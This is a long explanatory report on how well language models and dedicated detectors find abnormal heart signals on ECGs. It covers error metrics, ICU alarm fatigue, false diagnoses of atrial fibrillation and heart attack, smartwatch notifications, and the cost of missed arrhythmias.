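# Language Models as Detectors of Abnormal Heart Signals: Accuracy, False Alarms, Missed Arrhythmias and the Evidence Needed for Clinical Use

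## What counts as an abnormal heart signal, and how are a detector's errors measured?

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Doctors use it to find abnormal rhythms, heart attacks and faults in the tissue that carries the heart's electrical impulse. Computers have read ECGs alongside doctors for decades. Patients and researchers have recently begun to give these recordings to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and ask whether anything is wrong.

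A detector can raise a false alarm on a normal recording or miss an abnormality that is present. Counting either kind of error requires a definition of an abnormal heart signal, and several conflicting definitions are in use.

### Waves and intervals

A heartbeat begins as an electrical impulse in the upper chambers of the heart, the atria. The impulse passes through the atrioventricular node and spreads into the lower chambers, the ventricles, which do most of the pumping. On the trace, the atria produce a small bump, the P wave, as they activate. The ventricles produce a tall, narrow spike, the QRS complex, as they activate, and a broader hump, the T wave, as they recover electrically. The ST segment, between the QRS complex and the T wave, is normally almost flat, but a heart attack can raise or lower it.

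Many of the numbers cardiologists read off a trace are times between these landmarks, in milliseconds (ms). The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, so it measures how long the impulse takes to travel from the atria to the ventricles. Cleveland Clinic's *Table 1. ECG Parameters* gives 120 to 200 ms as normal. Anything above 200 ms means slow conduction.

The width of the QRS complex shows how long the ventricles take to activate. The usual limit is 120 ms, but sources differ slightly. *AHA/ACCF/HRS Recommendations for the Standardization and Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram* (Surawicz, Childers and colleagues, 2009), one of a set of standards from American cardiology societies, cites a range of 74 to 114 ms in 725 normal men and recommends treating anything over 110 ms as abnormal in people older than 16. A QRS complex of 115 ms is therefore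 normal by the Cleveland Clinic table but abnormal by the societies' standard.

The QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave and covers the activation and recovery of the ventricles. A long QT interval is associated with a risk of lethal heart rhythms. The interval shortens as the heart speeds up, so cardiologists correct it for heart rate and write the result as QTc. In *AHA/ACCF/HRS Recommendations for the Standardization and Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram*, another part of the 2009 set, Rautaharju, Surawicz and Gettes define a prolonged QTc as about 460 ms or more in women and 450 ms or more in men.

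Correcting the QT interval for heart rate can itself cause false alarms. The most widely used formula, which Bazett derived in 1920 from 39 young people, divides the QT interval by the square root of the time between beats in seconds. Fridericia's formula, from the same year, uses the cube root. For a QT interval of 400 ms at 90 beats a minute, or 0.667 seconds between beats, Bazett's formula gives 490 ms, which is prolonged for anyone. Fridericia's gives 458 ms, which is prolonged for a man but normal for a woman. Rautaharju and colleagues prefer newer formulas to both. They also want a person to check by eye any prolonged QT that a computer reports, because the end of the T wave is often hard to locate.

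### The rhythms that matter most

An arrhythmia is a heart rhythm that is too fast, too slow or irregular. Some are harmless and some kill within minutes.

In atrial fibrillation (AF), the atria quiver instead of beating. The P waves disappear, the QRS complexes come at irregular intervals, and the risk of stroke rises. Premature beats are single early beats from the atria or ventricles, and healthy people have them too. Ventricular tachycardia (VT) is a run of beats from the ventricles at more than 100 a minute, and it can lead to cardiac arrest. Cardiologists call it nonsustained if it stops by itself within 30 seconds. In ventricular fibrillation, the trace becomes irregular waves of changing shape and height, the heart stops pumping, and the patient dies without rapid treatment.

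In heart block, the impulse from the atria reaches the ventricles late or not at all. The *2018 ACC/AHA/HRS guideline on the evaluation and management of patients with bradycardia*, or slow heart rate (Kusumoto, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 2019), grades it by how many impulses get through. In first-degree block every impulse arrives, but late, with a PR interval above 200 ms. In second-degree block some impulses fail to arrive, and in third-degree block none do. Treatment can depend on a detail as small as whether the PR intervals on either side of a single dropped beat are the same. If they are, the block is Mobitz type II, and the guideline recommends a permanent pacemaker even for a patient who feels well, unless the cause is reversible. If the intervals vary, the block is Mobitz type I, and the patient generally needs a pacemaker only if it causes symptoms.

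Studies define ventricular tachycardia (VT) differently. *Incidence and Predictors of Ventricular Arrhythmias in Transthyretin Amyloid Cardiomyopathy*, a study of patients with a protein-deposit disease of the heart muscle, counts a run as VT when it has more than three beats. *Arrhythmias following Revascularization Procedures in the Course of Acute Myocardial Infarction*, a study of heart attack patients, requires three or more. Three ventricular beats in a row at 110 a minute are therefore a "triplet" in the first study and VT in the second. The heart attack study also defines a slower ventricular rhythm with a range of 60 to 125 beats a minute, so the same run fits that definition too. The *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS expert consensus statement on catheter ablation of ventricular arrhythmias* calls the various cut-off rates arbitrary and puts more weight on how the rhythm arises. The same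 detector can score differently on tests that use different definitions.

### A snapshot, a monitor and a wristwatch

The standard 12-lead ECG uses ten electrodes to record the heart's electrical activity from twelve viewpoints, usually for ten seconds. Someone ordered it for a reason, and a clinician will normally look at it. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of normal recordings, one in twenty healthy patients gets an unnecessary second look.

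If the same detector runs on a bedside monitor and classifies every ten seconds of trace, it covers 8,640 windows a day. A 5% false alarm rate would then produce 432 false flags a day from one patient with a normal heart. Real monitors use more elaborate rules, so this figure is only illustrative. Long recordings do make it less likely that an arrhythmia is missed entirely. An hour of AF fills 360 windows, and a detector that misses it in some will very probably catch it in others, unless something about that patient's trace causes the same error every time. Automatic rhythm analysis was already standard in hospital monitors when the American Heart Association published its *Practice standards for electrocardiographic monitoring in hospital settings* (2004). By the time of the *Update to Practice Standards for Electrocardiographic Monitoring in Hospital Settings* (2017), alarm management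 and the overuse of monitoring had become issues in their own right.

A watch or a phone attachment usually records a single lead, from a person who may be moving and is often healthy. Some devices record continuously, while others record only when the wearer feels something. One lead is often enough to show an irregular rhythm, but not to make a diagnosis that depends on several leads. There may also be no one nearby who can tell whether a flagged abnormality is real.

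### Abnormal compared with what?

Engineers call this kind of task anomaly detection. In their survey *Anomaly Detection*, Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009) describe anomalies as patterns that depart from "a well defined notion of normal behavior". For an ECG, "normal" can mean at least three things: usual in the population, usual for the patient, or free of any medically defined disorder.

Population limits come from percentiles. Rautaharju and colleagues cite an upper limit for the start of the ST segment in one chest lead of roughly 0.3 millivolts in white men under 40 and 0.15 in white women, set at the 98th percentile of normal people, so 2% of normal people exceed it. If a program checked twenty unrelated measurements this way, about a third of healthy people would exceed at least one limit. ECG measurements are related, so the true share would be lower, but still above 2%. The limits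 also vary with age, sex and ethnic group, and a detector that has learned "normal" from one group will flag healthy members of another.

Neural networks can learn what is normal in a population without being given a list of measurements. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic-Aware Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining for Equitable Rare Cardiac Diagnosis*, hide parts of a trace and train a network to fill them in. For a new recording, they square the difference between the real trace and the network's restoration at each point, scale it by the network's uncertainty there, and average the results into a single anomaly score. A high score means that the trace was far from the network's restoration, given its uncertainty. Because the score does not identify the reason, the researchers add a second stage that sorts recordings into named types.

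A patient's earlier recordings can also reveal a concerning change when the current reading is normal. Suppose a man's QTc rises from 395 ms to 445 ms after he starts a new drug. Both values are within the normal range, but the 50 ms rise exceeds the 30 ms at which American drug regulators want a change reported, according to Rautaharju and colleagues. A program given only the second recording cannot detect the rise.

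Finally, clinical definitions depend on what a finding means for the patient, which often depends on the circumstances. Kusumoto and colleagues define sinus bradycardia as a resting rhythm from the heart's natural pacemaker of less than 50 beats a minute. They also list sleep and physical conditioning among its causes, and state that a slow rate at night does not by itself justify fitting a pacemaker. Duration matters too. A flat line between two beats is normal, but more than three seconds without a new impulse from the natural pacemaker counts as a pause.

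Bundle branch block can be abnormal by one of these standards and not by another. The impulse normally runs down two bundles of fibres, one to each ventricle. When one bundle fails, that ventricle activates late and the QRS complex widens to 120 ms or more. Every such beat is abnormal compared with the population, but it may be no change from the patient's own record, since many people live with the block for years. The block may also come and go, because some blocks appear only at fast or slow heart rates, as Surawicz and colleagues explain. Its clinical importance depends on the side and the patient's history. A block on the left markedly raises the likelihood of structural heart disease, according to Kusumoto and colleagues, and usually calls for an ultrasound scan of the heart. A bedside monitor is therefore useless if it flags every wide beat in a patient with an old, known block, and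 it is right for the monitor to adapt to those beats. But a program that accepts the wide beats on the same patient's first ever 12-lead ECG has missed an important finding.

Motion artefact is the reverse case. When a patient shivers, scratches or brushes their teeth, the electrodes pick up jagged waves that can look like VT. The signal differs from both the population norm and the patient's own baseline, although nothing is wrong with the heart. Chandola and colleagues list noise that resembles real anomalies among the field's persistent difficulties. Whether flagging it is an error depends on how the data are labelled. The 116 "anomaly types" in the data of Huang and colleagues include acquisition artefacts, so a detector that flags a loose electrode is counted as correct. On a ward, the same flag is a false alarm, or at best a prompt to reattach the electrode.

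From here on, an abnormal recording means one that shows a clinically defined abnormality, since that is what a patient who asks a chatbot about a heart trace wants to know about.

### Counting the errors

Sensitivity is the share of truly abnormal recordings that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of truly normal recordings that it does not flag. A patient or nurse knows whether a recording was flagged but not whether it is truly abnormal, so they need different measures. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged recordings that are truly abnormal. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged recordings that are truly normal.

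If a detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity reads 10,000 strips from wearables, of which 1% are abnormal, it flags 95 of the 100 abnormal strips and misses 5. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 normal strips. Only 95 of the 590 flags are correct, which gives a PPV of about 16%, so about five in six flags are false alarms.

In general:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

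Prevalence here is the share of recordings that are abnormal. The same detector does very different things to different groups:

| Abnormal strips per 10,000 | True flags | False flags | Misses | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 50 | 68% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 5 | 16% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 500 | fewer than 1 | 2% |

Mobitz type II block, a heart block that calls for a pacemaker, appeared in fewer than 0.002% of the recordings that Huang and colleagues collected. At a rate of 0.002%, a detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity would find 19 of the 20 cases in a million ECGs and raise about 50,000 false alarms.

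Even if the detector in the worked example caught all 100 abnormal strips, its PPV would rise only from 16% to 17%. Raising its specificity from 95% to 99% instead would cut the false flags to 99 and lift the PPV to 49%.

The detector's negative predictive value of 99.9% in the example is less reassuring than it sounds, because a program that calls every strip normal would reach 99%, the share of strips that are normal. That program would also have an accuracy of 99%, higher than the detector's 95%, even though it would miss every abnormal strip. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, makes the difference clear, at 95% for the detector and 50% for the program.

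Many detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a recording is flagged. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so the right setting depends on the harm each kind of error causes. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random abnormal recording scores higher than a random normal one. Guessing would give 50%. The AUROC is adequate for comparing detectors, but a hospital can't use it to work out how many alarms it will get.

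Testing a detector on a small sample can leave its specificity and PPV uncertain. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* cites an evaluation of a computer program on 200 ECGs recorded before patients reached hospital, half of them from people with a type of heart attack that raises the ST segment. The program flagged 58 of the 100 heart attacks and none of the other 100 recordings, so its sensitivity was 58% and its specificity and PPV were both 100%. But with only 100 recordings from people without such a heart attack, the true specificity could plausibly have been as low as 96%. If 1% of the people tested were having this kind of heart attack, the PPV could then be anywhere from 13% to 100%. When the program missed the diagnosis, one of its most common statements was that the data quality prohibited interpretation. These refusals count as misses here, which is fair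 from the patient's point of view if nobody follows them up.

All of these measures assume that the correct answer is known. *Automated ECG Interpretation* (Macfarlane and Kennedy, 2021) describes a European project that tested ECG programs on 1,220 patients against two standards, the patients' clinical diagnoses and the joint opinion of eight cardiologists who read the traces. Sensitivity and specificity differed significantly between the two standards. For example, a patient with a thickened heart muscle may have an ECG that looks almost normal, so a program's report of "normal" would count as correct against the cardiologists' reading but as an error against the clinical diagnosis.

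### Who or what does the reading

That project dates from the 1970s and 1980s, but Hubert Pipberger's laboratory in Washington had begun work on computerised ECG reading in 1957. Around 1971 the Glasgow Royal Infirmary was routinely reading ECGs with a small computer run by two technicians. *Automated ECG Report as a Factor in the Clinical Decision Pathway* reports that the first comparison of such programs, in 1976, put their overall accuracy at 80% and concluded that an experienced physician should check the results. By 2006 computers were reading more than 100 million ECGs a year. Half a century after Pipberger's laboratory began its work, a Japanese task force's *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* still found the accuracy unsatisfactory by expert standards.

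These programs are dedicated detectors, which are built only to find defined abnormalities in a signal. The older ones apply written rules, and many newer ones are neural networks. Elhussain, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in electrocardiogram interpretation for cardiovascular diagnosis and risk prediction*, reviewed 108 studies of artificial intelligence on ECGs and found that AF was the most mature target. Scores were often high on public benchmark datasets but generally lower in large clinical groups and on data from outside the original source.

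General-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were not trained specifically for ECGs, and they take an ECG as an image or as numbers in a prompt. ECG-specialised language models such as PULSE and GEM fall between these and dedicated detectors, because researchers have trained them further on ECG images or signals paired with text. Han, Beyan and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Large language models in medical time series analysis*. They see language models as attractive because they can take in the patient's history, explain a finding and answer follow-up questions, whereas a dedicated detector generally only returns a label or a risk score from a fixed list.

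## What do false alarms cost patients and staff?

A false alarm on a hospital monitor takes little of a nurse's time, but one monitor can raise hundreds of alarms a day. A doctor may respond to a false reading of a single ECG with drugs, tests or an emergency procedure.

### Alarms in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, counted every monitor alarm for 31 days in the five adult intensive care units of a San Francisco hospital. The study included all 461 patients treated in the units' 77 beds. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms, of which 1,154,201 were for arrhythmias, 612,927 were for vital signs outside their set limits, and 791,632 were for technical problems such as a noisy signal or a failed electrode.

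Most of the alarms were silent text messages on a screen. The 381,560 that made a sound averaged 187 a day per occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes. Premature beats accounted for 854,901 alarms, and the hospital had set most kinds of premature-beat alarm to be silent. The researchers counted silent alarms too because nurses still notice them and have to decide whether to respond.

Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 arrhythmia alarms by hand, covering six types that the hospital considered important enough to make a sound. They looked at all seven available ECG leads and, where necessary, at blood pressure and blood oxygen traces. They judged 88.8% of the alarms to be false.

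| Alarm | Number checked | False |
|---|---|---|
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | 158 | 32% |
| VT | 3,861 | 87% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (a run of ventricular beats at 50 to 100 a minute) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Pause of three seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (ventricular beats at 50 a minute or fewer) | 1,260 | 97% |

One patient produced 5,725 of these alarms, or 45%. This patient had left bundle branch block, and the monitor failed to count the QRS complexes because they were too small in the limb leads, although they were large enough in the chest lead. This patient alone does not explain the high overall share of false alarms. Even if all of this patient's alarms were false, at least 79% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

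A correct alarm may also need no response. Of the 502 true VT alarms, 334 came from a patient whose implanted device quickly ended each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes lasting 30 seconds or more, the duration at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died. A monitor that waited 30 seconds before sounding would avoid most of the unnecessary alarms, but it would also delay the alarm for a cardiac arrest by half a minute, which Drew and colleagues consider too long. A ten-second wait would have removed 85% of the true VT alarms.

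These figures come from one hospital with one make of monitor. Lehman, Moody and colleagues (2026) collected VT alarms from three American hospitals and three makes of monitor for *VTaC*. They took no more than five alarms from each patient record, so that no patient could dominate the dataset, and at least two experts labelled each alarm independently. Of the 5,037 alarms in the final dataset, 71% were false. The labels are uncertain, since the first two experts disagreed on 21% of the alarms they reviewed. In both studies, the experts checked only moments when a monitor had raised an alarm, so neither study shows how many arrhythmias the monitors missed.

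### What sets off a false VT alarm

A monitor raises a ventricular tachycardia (VT) alarm when it detects a run of wide, fast beats. Loose electrodes, movement and electrical interference can produce waves of that shape. Makers also tune monitors for high sensitivity because prolonged VT can kill, as Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2026) explain in *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU*.

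In one false alarm that Drew and colleagues examined, six of the seven leads appeared to show VT. The seventh showed a normal rhythm, and the patient's blood pressure had not changed. The researchers think the patient was probably doing something like brushing their teeth. The bedside screen usually displayed only two leads, and the seventh was not one of them, so a nurse relying on it could easily have believed the alarm.

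Other heart rhythms can also resemble VT. During AF, for example, a fast heart rate can make the impulse take an abnormal path through the ventricles, which widens the QRS complex. Lehman and colleagues give such a case as their example of a false alarm and add that distinguishing it from VT may require the patient's earlier ECG.

Better electrodes would solve only part of the problem. Drew and colleagues rated the signal quality as poor in just 9% of the false arrhythmia alarms. Many of the rest seemed to come from a brief movement in an otherwise good trace. Others occurred because patients with bundle branch block or a pacemaker had wide QRS complexes. The monitors had a setting for patients with pacemakers, but staff had switched it on for only a third of them.

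Unsuitable limits caused many more alarms. One patient with persistent AF had an average heart rate of 130 to 135 beats a minute, but nobody changed the default upper limit of 130, and the monitor raised an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. In the cardiac unit, monitors also raised 6,196 alarms for changes in the ST segment. Only 9% of those changes lasted more than a minute, the minimum for a diagnosis of reduced blood flow to the heart muscle. Short changes can occur when a patient turns over in bed.

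### How alarm fatigue develops

Alarm fatigue is a learned response. In psychology experiments, people who hear many false alarms soon ignore them or respond more slowly, according to *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015). For that study, researchers filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that they took longer to respond when a patient's monitor had raised more unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so something else about those patients or shifts could explain part of the delay.

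Slower responses can be reasonable. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues later filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children over 551 hours, and only 50 of the 11,745 alarms needed action, Becker's Hospital Review reported. The nurses typically responded within 1.2 minutes to alarms for lethal arrhythmias and within 10.4 minutes to other alarms, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. No delay endangered a child, HealthDay reported. The nurses were good at predicting which alarms mattered, but their response times rose by 15% with each hour of a shift. A nurse who relies on prediction will also be slowest when a real emergency resembles the usual false alarm.

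Some staff go on to silence alarms without checking the patient. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025), an interview study of intensive care nurses, one nurse said that when the same alarm had sounded for days, "I would just press the button to silence it". Another recalled a patient whose blood pressure suddenly dropped while a colleague had her back turned. Someone had silenced the blood pressure alarm, so staff noticed the drop late. They resuscitated the patient, who did not recover fully.

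In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021), intensive care nurses responded ineffectively to 61% of alarms, meaning they silenced, ignored or switched off the alarm without looking for its cause, or responded late. Training reduced the figure to 53%.

Staff can also widen the limits that set off an alarm, which may be appropriate. Raising the limit from 130 to 150 for the patient with persistent AF would have stopped most of the heart rate alarms without hiding any new problem. The same change could be dangerous after surgery, when a heart rate of 140 may be the first sign of bleeding. *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), an alert from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, lists unsafe limits among the consequences of alarm fatigue, along with staff turning alarms down or off.

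Alarms burden staff and patients even when nobody misses an emergency. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (2020) reports that intensive care nurses spend 35% of their working hours reacting to alarms. Drew and colleagues report that alarms also interrupt patients' sleep and frighten patients and their families. In the patient satisfaction survey at the researchers' hospital, the question about noise consistently received a low score.

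### Deaths and injuries

The Joint Commission received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty ended in death and 13 in permanent loss of function. Staff had wrongly turned alarms off in 36, and the alarm settings were wrong in 21. One patient, a 60-year-old man with a head injury, died after his heart rate rose and his blood oxygen fell. Both changes set off alarms, but staff did not respond until an hour later, when another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing.

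The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database of device problems contained reports of 566 alarm-related deaths between January 2005 and June 2010, according to the Joint Commission. Such totals depend heavily on which deaths count as alarm-related. Analysts at the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority found 187 deaths in reports that mentioned monitors or alarms, but connected only 35 to how staff or equipment had handled an alarm.

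These figures include deaths involving ventilators, infusion pumps and other devices, and some of the deaths involved alarms that were missing or too quiet to hear, so none of the figures is a count of deaths from false ECG alarms. Most reporting is voluntary, so the true number of alarm-related deaths is probably higher. The Joint Commission says its figures can't be used to determine how common such events are or whether they are increasing.

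Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing the alarms, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

### Do fewer alarms make patients safer?

Few researchers have tested whether removing unnecessary alarms helps patients, as it should if alarm fatigue harms them. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviewed nine studies of how intensive care nurses manage alarms. In one, adjusting the limits for heart rate and breathing rate by about 15% cut unnecessary alarms by up to 43%. In another, the total number of alarms rose after nurses tailored the limits to each patient.

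The nine studies mostly measured alarms, fatigue and nurses' knowledge, and rarely measured patient outcomes. Many were improvement projects in a single unit, where other changes at the time could have affected the results. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the studies do not show a direct improvement in patient safety. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, reviewed 13 publications and found little direct evidence that such programmes improve patient surveillance or that their benefits last.

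Reducing alarms may not relieve alarm fatigue. In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service*, Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) changed the default settings of heart monitors in one intensive care unit and gave its nurses extra training, but this was not enough to improve alarm fatigue. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023), researchers have not established how strongly the number of alarms affects fatigue, or agreed on how to measure it.

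There is good evidence that most alarms are unnecessary and that nurses respond slowly to many of them. The evidence that removing unnecessary alarms prevents deaths is weak, partly because such deaths are too rare for a study of one unit to detect a change. Some alarms still look safe to remove. None of the 4,361 alarms for accelerated ventricular rhythm in the San Francisco study accompanied a cardiac or respiratory arrest, and guidelines do not recommend treating that rhythm in hospital. The hospital has since made this alarm silent and expected the change to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month. Programs that try to suppress only false alarms are riskier, because they can also suppress a true one.

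### When a doctor acts on the reading

Treating what a monitor detects can do more harm than ignoring it. When hospitals began monitoring heart rhythms in the late 1960s, doctors believed that premature beats led to ventricular tachycardia or fibrillation, and nurses had standing orders to treat them with drugs. Drew and colleagues recount that in 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed that more patients died on such drugs than on placebo. The treatment caused harm even though the monitors had detected the beats correctly.

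A patient treated because of a false reading takes the same risks with no chance of benefit. Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation and Its Clinical Consequences*, reviewed 2,298 ECGs from 1,085 patients that a computer had labelled as AF. The label was wrong on 442 ECGs (19%) from 382 patients. For 92 of those patients, the doctor who ordered the ECG failed to correct the mistake. As a result, 39 patients received inappropriate treatment, including blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding, and drugs to control heart rhythm, which can cause arrhythmias. Ninety had unnecessary tests, and 43 were given an incorrect final diagnosis of AF.

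The computer's PPV was 81%, far higher than the 11% for the arrhythmia alarms in San Francisco. But a nurse who doubts an alarm can simply look at the patient, whereas a doctor who accepts a false diagnosis of AF may prescribe a blood thinner for years. A high PPV may also make people less likely to check the computer's diagnosis. Doctors corrected the computer for about three-quarters of the misdiagnosed patients, so the harm depended on the doctors' errors as well as the computer's.

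A false reading of a heart attack can lead to urgent, invasive treatment. If an ECG shows a raised ST segment, the hospital may call in a team to pass a catheter into the coronary arteries and open a blockage. The patient receives blood thinners, X-rays and an injection of dye, and the puncture where the catheter enters can bleed. *"False-Positive" Cardiac Catheterization Laboratory Activation Among Patients With Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction* (Larson, Menssen and colleagues, 2007) reports on 1,335 patients who had this emergency examination. In 14% of them, doctors found no artery that could explain a heart attack. Some of these patients had another serious heart condition, such as inflammation of the heart muscle, so the examination was not always wasted.

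*Prevalence and Factors Associated With False-Positive ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction Diagnoses* (McCabe, Armstrong and colleagues, 2012) found a much higher rate, with false alarms making up 36% of the 411 times emergency doctors called in the team. That count includes patients who never had the examination, which partly explains the difference. Doctors made these decisions from symptoms as well as the ECG, so neither figure is a computer's error rate.

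### Warnings from a watch

*Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* (Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of the Apple Heart Study, which enrolled 419,297 Apple Watch owners who reported no history of atrial fibrillation. The watch measured the wearer's pulse with a light sensor and sent a notification if the pulse was repeatedly irregular. Over a median of 117 days, 2,161 people (0.52%) received a notification. The rate was 3.1% among people aged 65 or over and 0.16% among those under 40.

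The researchers sent notified participants an ECG patch to wear for up to a week. Of the 450 who returned a usable recording, 34% had AF on it. Some of the other 66% may still have had AF when they were notified, because AF can come and go and participants put on the patch about two weeks later, on average. A better test is whether the patch showed AF at the moment of a further notification. It did for 72 of 86 people, a PPV of 84%. The PPV of a first notification may be lower, because all 86 had already received one and were therefore more likely than other wearers to have AF.

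Many people seek medical care after a notification. In a survey after 90 days, 57% of the notified participants who responded had contacted a health care provider outside the study. Wyatt, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical Evaluation and Diagnostic Yield Following Evaluation of Abnormal Pulse Detected Using Apple Watch*, examined the records of 264 patients who had reported an abnormal pulse from their watch to the Mayo Clinic. Only 30 (11%) received a heart diagnosis that called for action. Most of the 264 had come because of something they saw on the watch other than an explicit alert. Of the 41 who had received an alert, six were given such a diagnosis.

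Warnings can also cause anxiety. In *Wearable Devices, Health Care Use, and Psychological Well-Being in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, Rosman and colleagues (2024) surveyed 172 patients, about half of whom used a wearable. Around a fifth of the users reported intense fear or anxiety in response to notifications of an irregular rhythm. Users were also more preoccupied with their symptoms than non-users, but worried patients may be more likely to buy a watch, so it is hard to tell how much the device contributed. All of the patients already had AF, so many of the notifications that frightened them were probably correct.

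## What do missed arrhythmias cost, and how should the two errors be weighed?

The harm from a missed arrhythmia depends mainly on how long the patient can go without treatment. That is a few minutes in ventricular fibrillation but often years in atrial fibrillation, which leaves many chances to find the rhythm later.

### From minutes to years

A patient in ventricular fibrillation needs an electric shock from a defibrillator. Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, studied 3,723 people in the Netherlands who had a witnessed collapse with this rhythm outside hospital. The first shock ended the fibrillation in 93% of patients when it came within six minutes of the emergency call, and in 75% when it came after more than 16 minutes. With each extra minute of delay, the chance of leaving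 hospital alive fell by 6% of its previous value, so ten extra minutes would cut it by almost half.

About half of the patients survived, but someone had seen them collapse, and in 84% of cases bystanders or first responders began resuscitation before the ambulance arrived. A patient whose monitor misses the fibrillation may get no help until a nurse happens to look or another alarm sounds. Irreversible brain injury accelerates after about four minutes without chest compressions, according to the 2026 review *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*.

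Hospitals aim to be much faster. The American Heart Association recommends a shock within two minutes, according to *Epinephrine before defibrillation in patients with shockable in-hospital cardiac arrest*. *Delayed time to defibrillation after in-hospital cardiac arrest* (2008) covered 6,789 patients at 369 American hospitals whose hearts had stopped pumping because of ventricular fibrillation or VT. The New York Sun reported that 39% of patients shocked within two minutes survived to leave hospital, compared with 22% of those who waited longer. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the delay may not explain the whole gap. *Automated external cardioversion defibrillation monitoring in cardiac arrest* cites a registry in which more than 30% of in-hospital arrests involved a wait of over two minutes.

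Sustained VT, which lasts 30 seconds or more, is less predictable. Some patients lose their pulse at once and need a shock just as urgently. Others stay awake with a stable blood pressure for hours, but the rhythm can turn into fibrillation. Five of the six San Francisco patients who had such episodes died, although their other illnesses may have contributed.

In complete (third-degree) heart block, a slower natural pacemaker lower in the heart usually takes over, and the patient may be tired or faint for days or weeks before anything worse happens. If this backup fails, the heart stops. Before artificial pacemakers existed, many patients died within a year or two. We have no good modern figure for survival without treatment, because withholding a pacemaker to measure it would be unethical.

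Long pauses in the heartbeat range from harmless to fatal. A three-second pause during sleep may need no treatment, while a ten-second pause will usually make a standing person faint. *Prevalence and Prognostic Significance of Bradyarrhythmias in Patients Screened for Atrial Fibrillation* used implanted monitors set to detect pauses of three seconds or more, so a missed pause in such data could be harmless or long enough to cause fainting.

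A prolonged QTc does no damage by itself, but it raises the risk of torsades de pointes, a fast ventricular rhythm in which the QRS complexes seem to twist around the baseline. Torsades may stop on its own or turn into ventricular fibrillation. Doctors generally become much more concerned once the QTc passes 500 ms, but most people with such a reading never develop torsades. The risk also depends on their drugs, potassium level and heart rate, so survival can't be estimated from the QTc alone. If a prolonged QTc is missed, doctors lose a chance to prevent torsades, for example by stopping a drug, and may have only minutes to treat the patient once it begins.

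AF does most of its harm through stroke. In *Implantable loop recorder detection of atrial fibrillation to prevent stroke*, Svendsen, Diederichsen and colleagues (2021) report that people with AF have five times the stroke risk of people without it. In planning their trial, they assumed that older people with undetected AF would have two strokes per 100 person-years. At that rate, each day without a diagnosis carries a stroke risk of about 1 in 18,000, so a watch that detects AF three days late does its owner almost no harm. If AF goes undetected for five years, the stroke risk approaches 10%, although treatment would not prevent all of those strokes.

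### Finding more AF did not clearly prevent strokes

Svendsen and colleagues tested whether finding AF earlier prevents strokes. Their LOOP trial enrolled 6,004 Danes aged 70 to 90 who had no known AF but had at least one condition that raises the risk of stroke, such as high blood pressure. The researchers randomly assigned 1,501 to receive a small ECG recorder under the skin and 4,503 to usual care. The recorders monitored the heart continuously for a median of just over three years, and a doctor reviewed their transmissions daily. If a recorder detected AF that lasted at least six minutes, the researchers recommended a blood thinner.

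Half of the participants were in the trial for more than 5.4 years. The results were:

| Outcome | Implanted recorder | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| AF diagnosed | 31.8% | 12.2% |
| Started a blood thinner | 29.7% | 13.1% |
| Stroke, or a clot blocking another artery | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| Major bleeding | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| Death from any cause | 11.2% | 11.3% |

The rate of strokes and clots was 20% lower with the recorder, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from a 39% reduction to a 5% increase). Major bleeding was 26% more frequent, also not a significant difference. If both differences are real, screening 62 people would prevent one stroke or clot over six years, and screening 84 would cause one additional major bleed.

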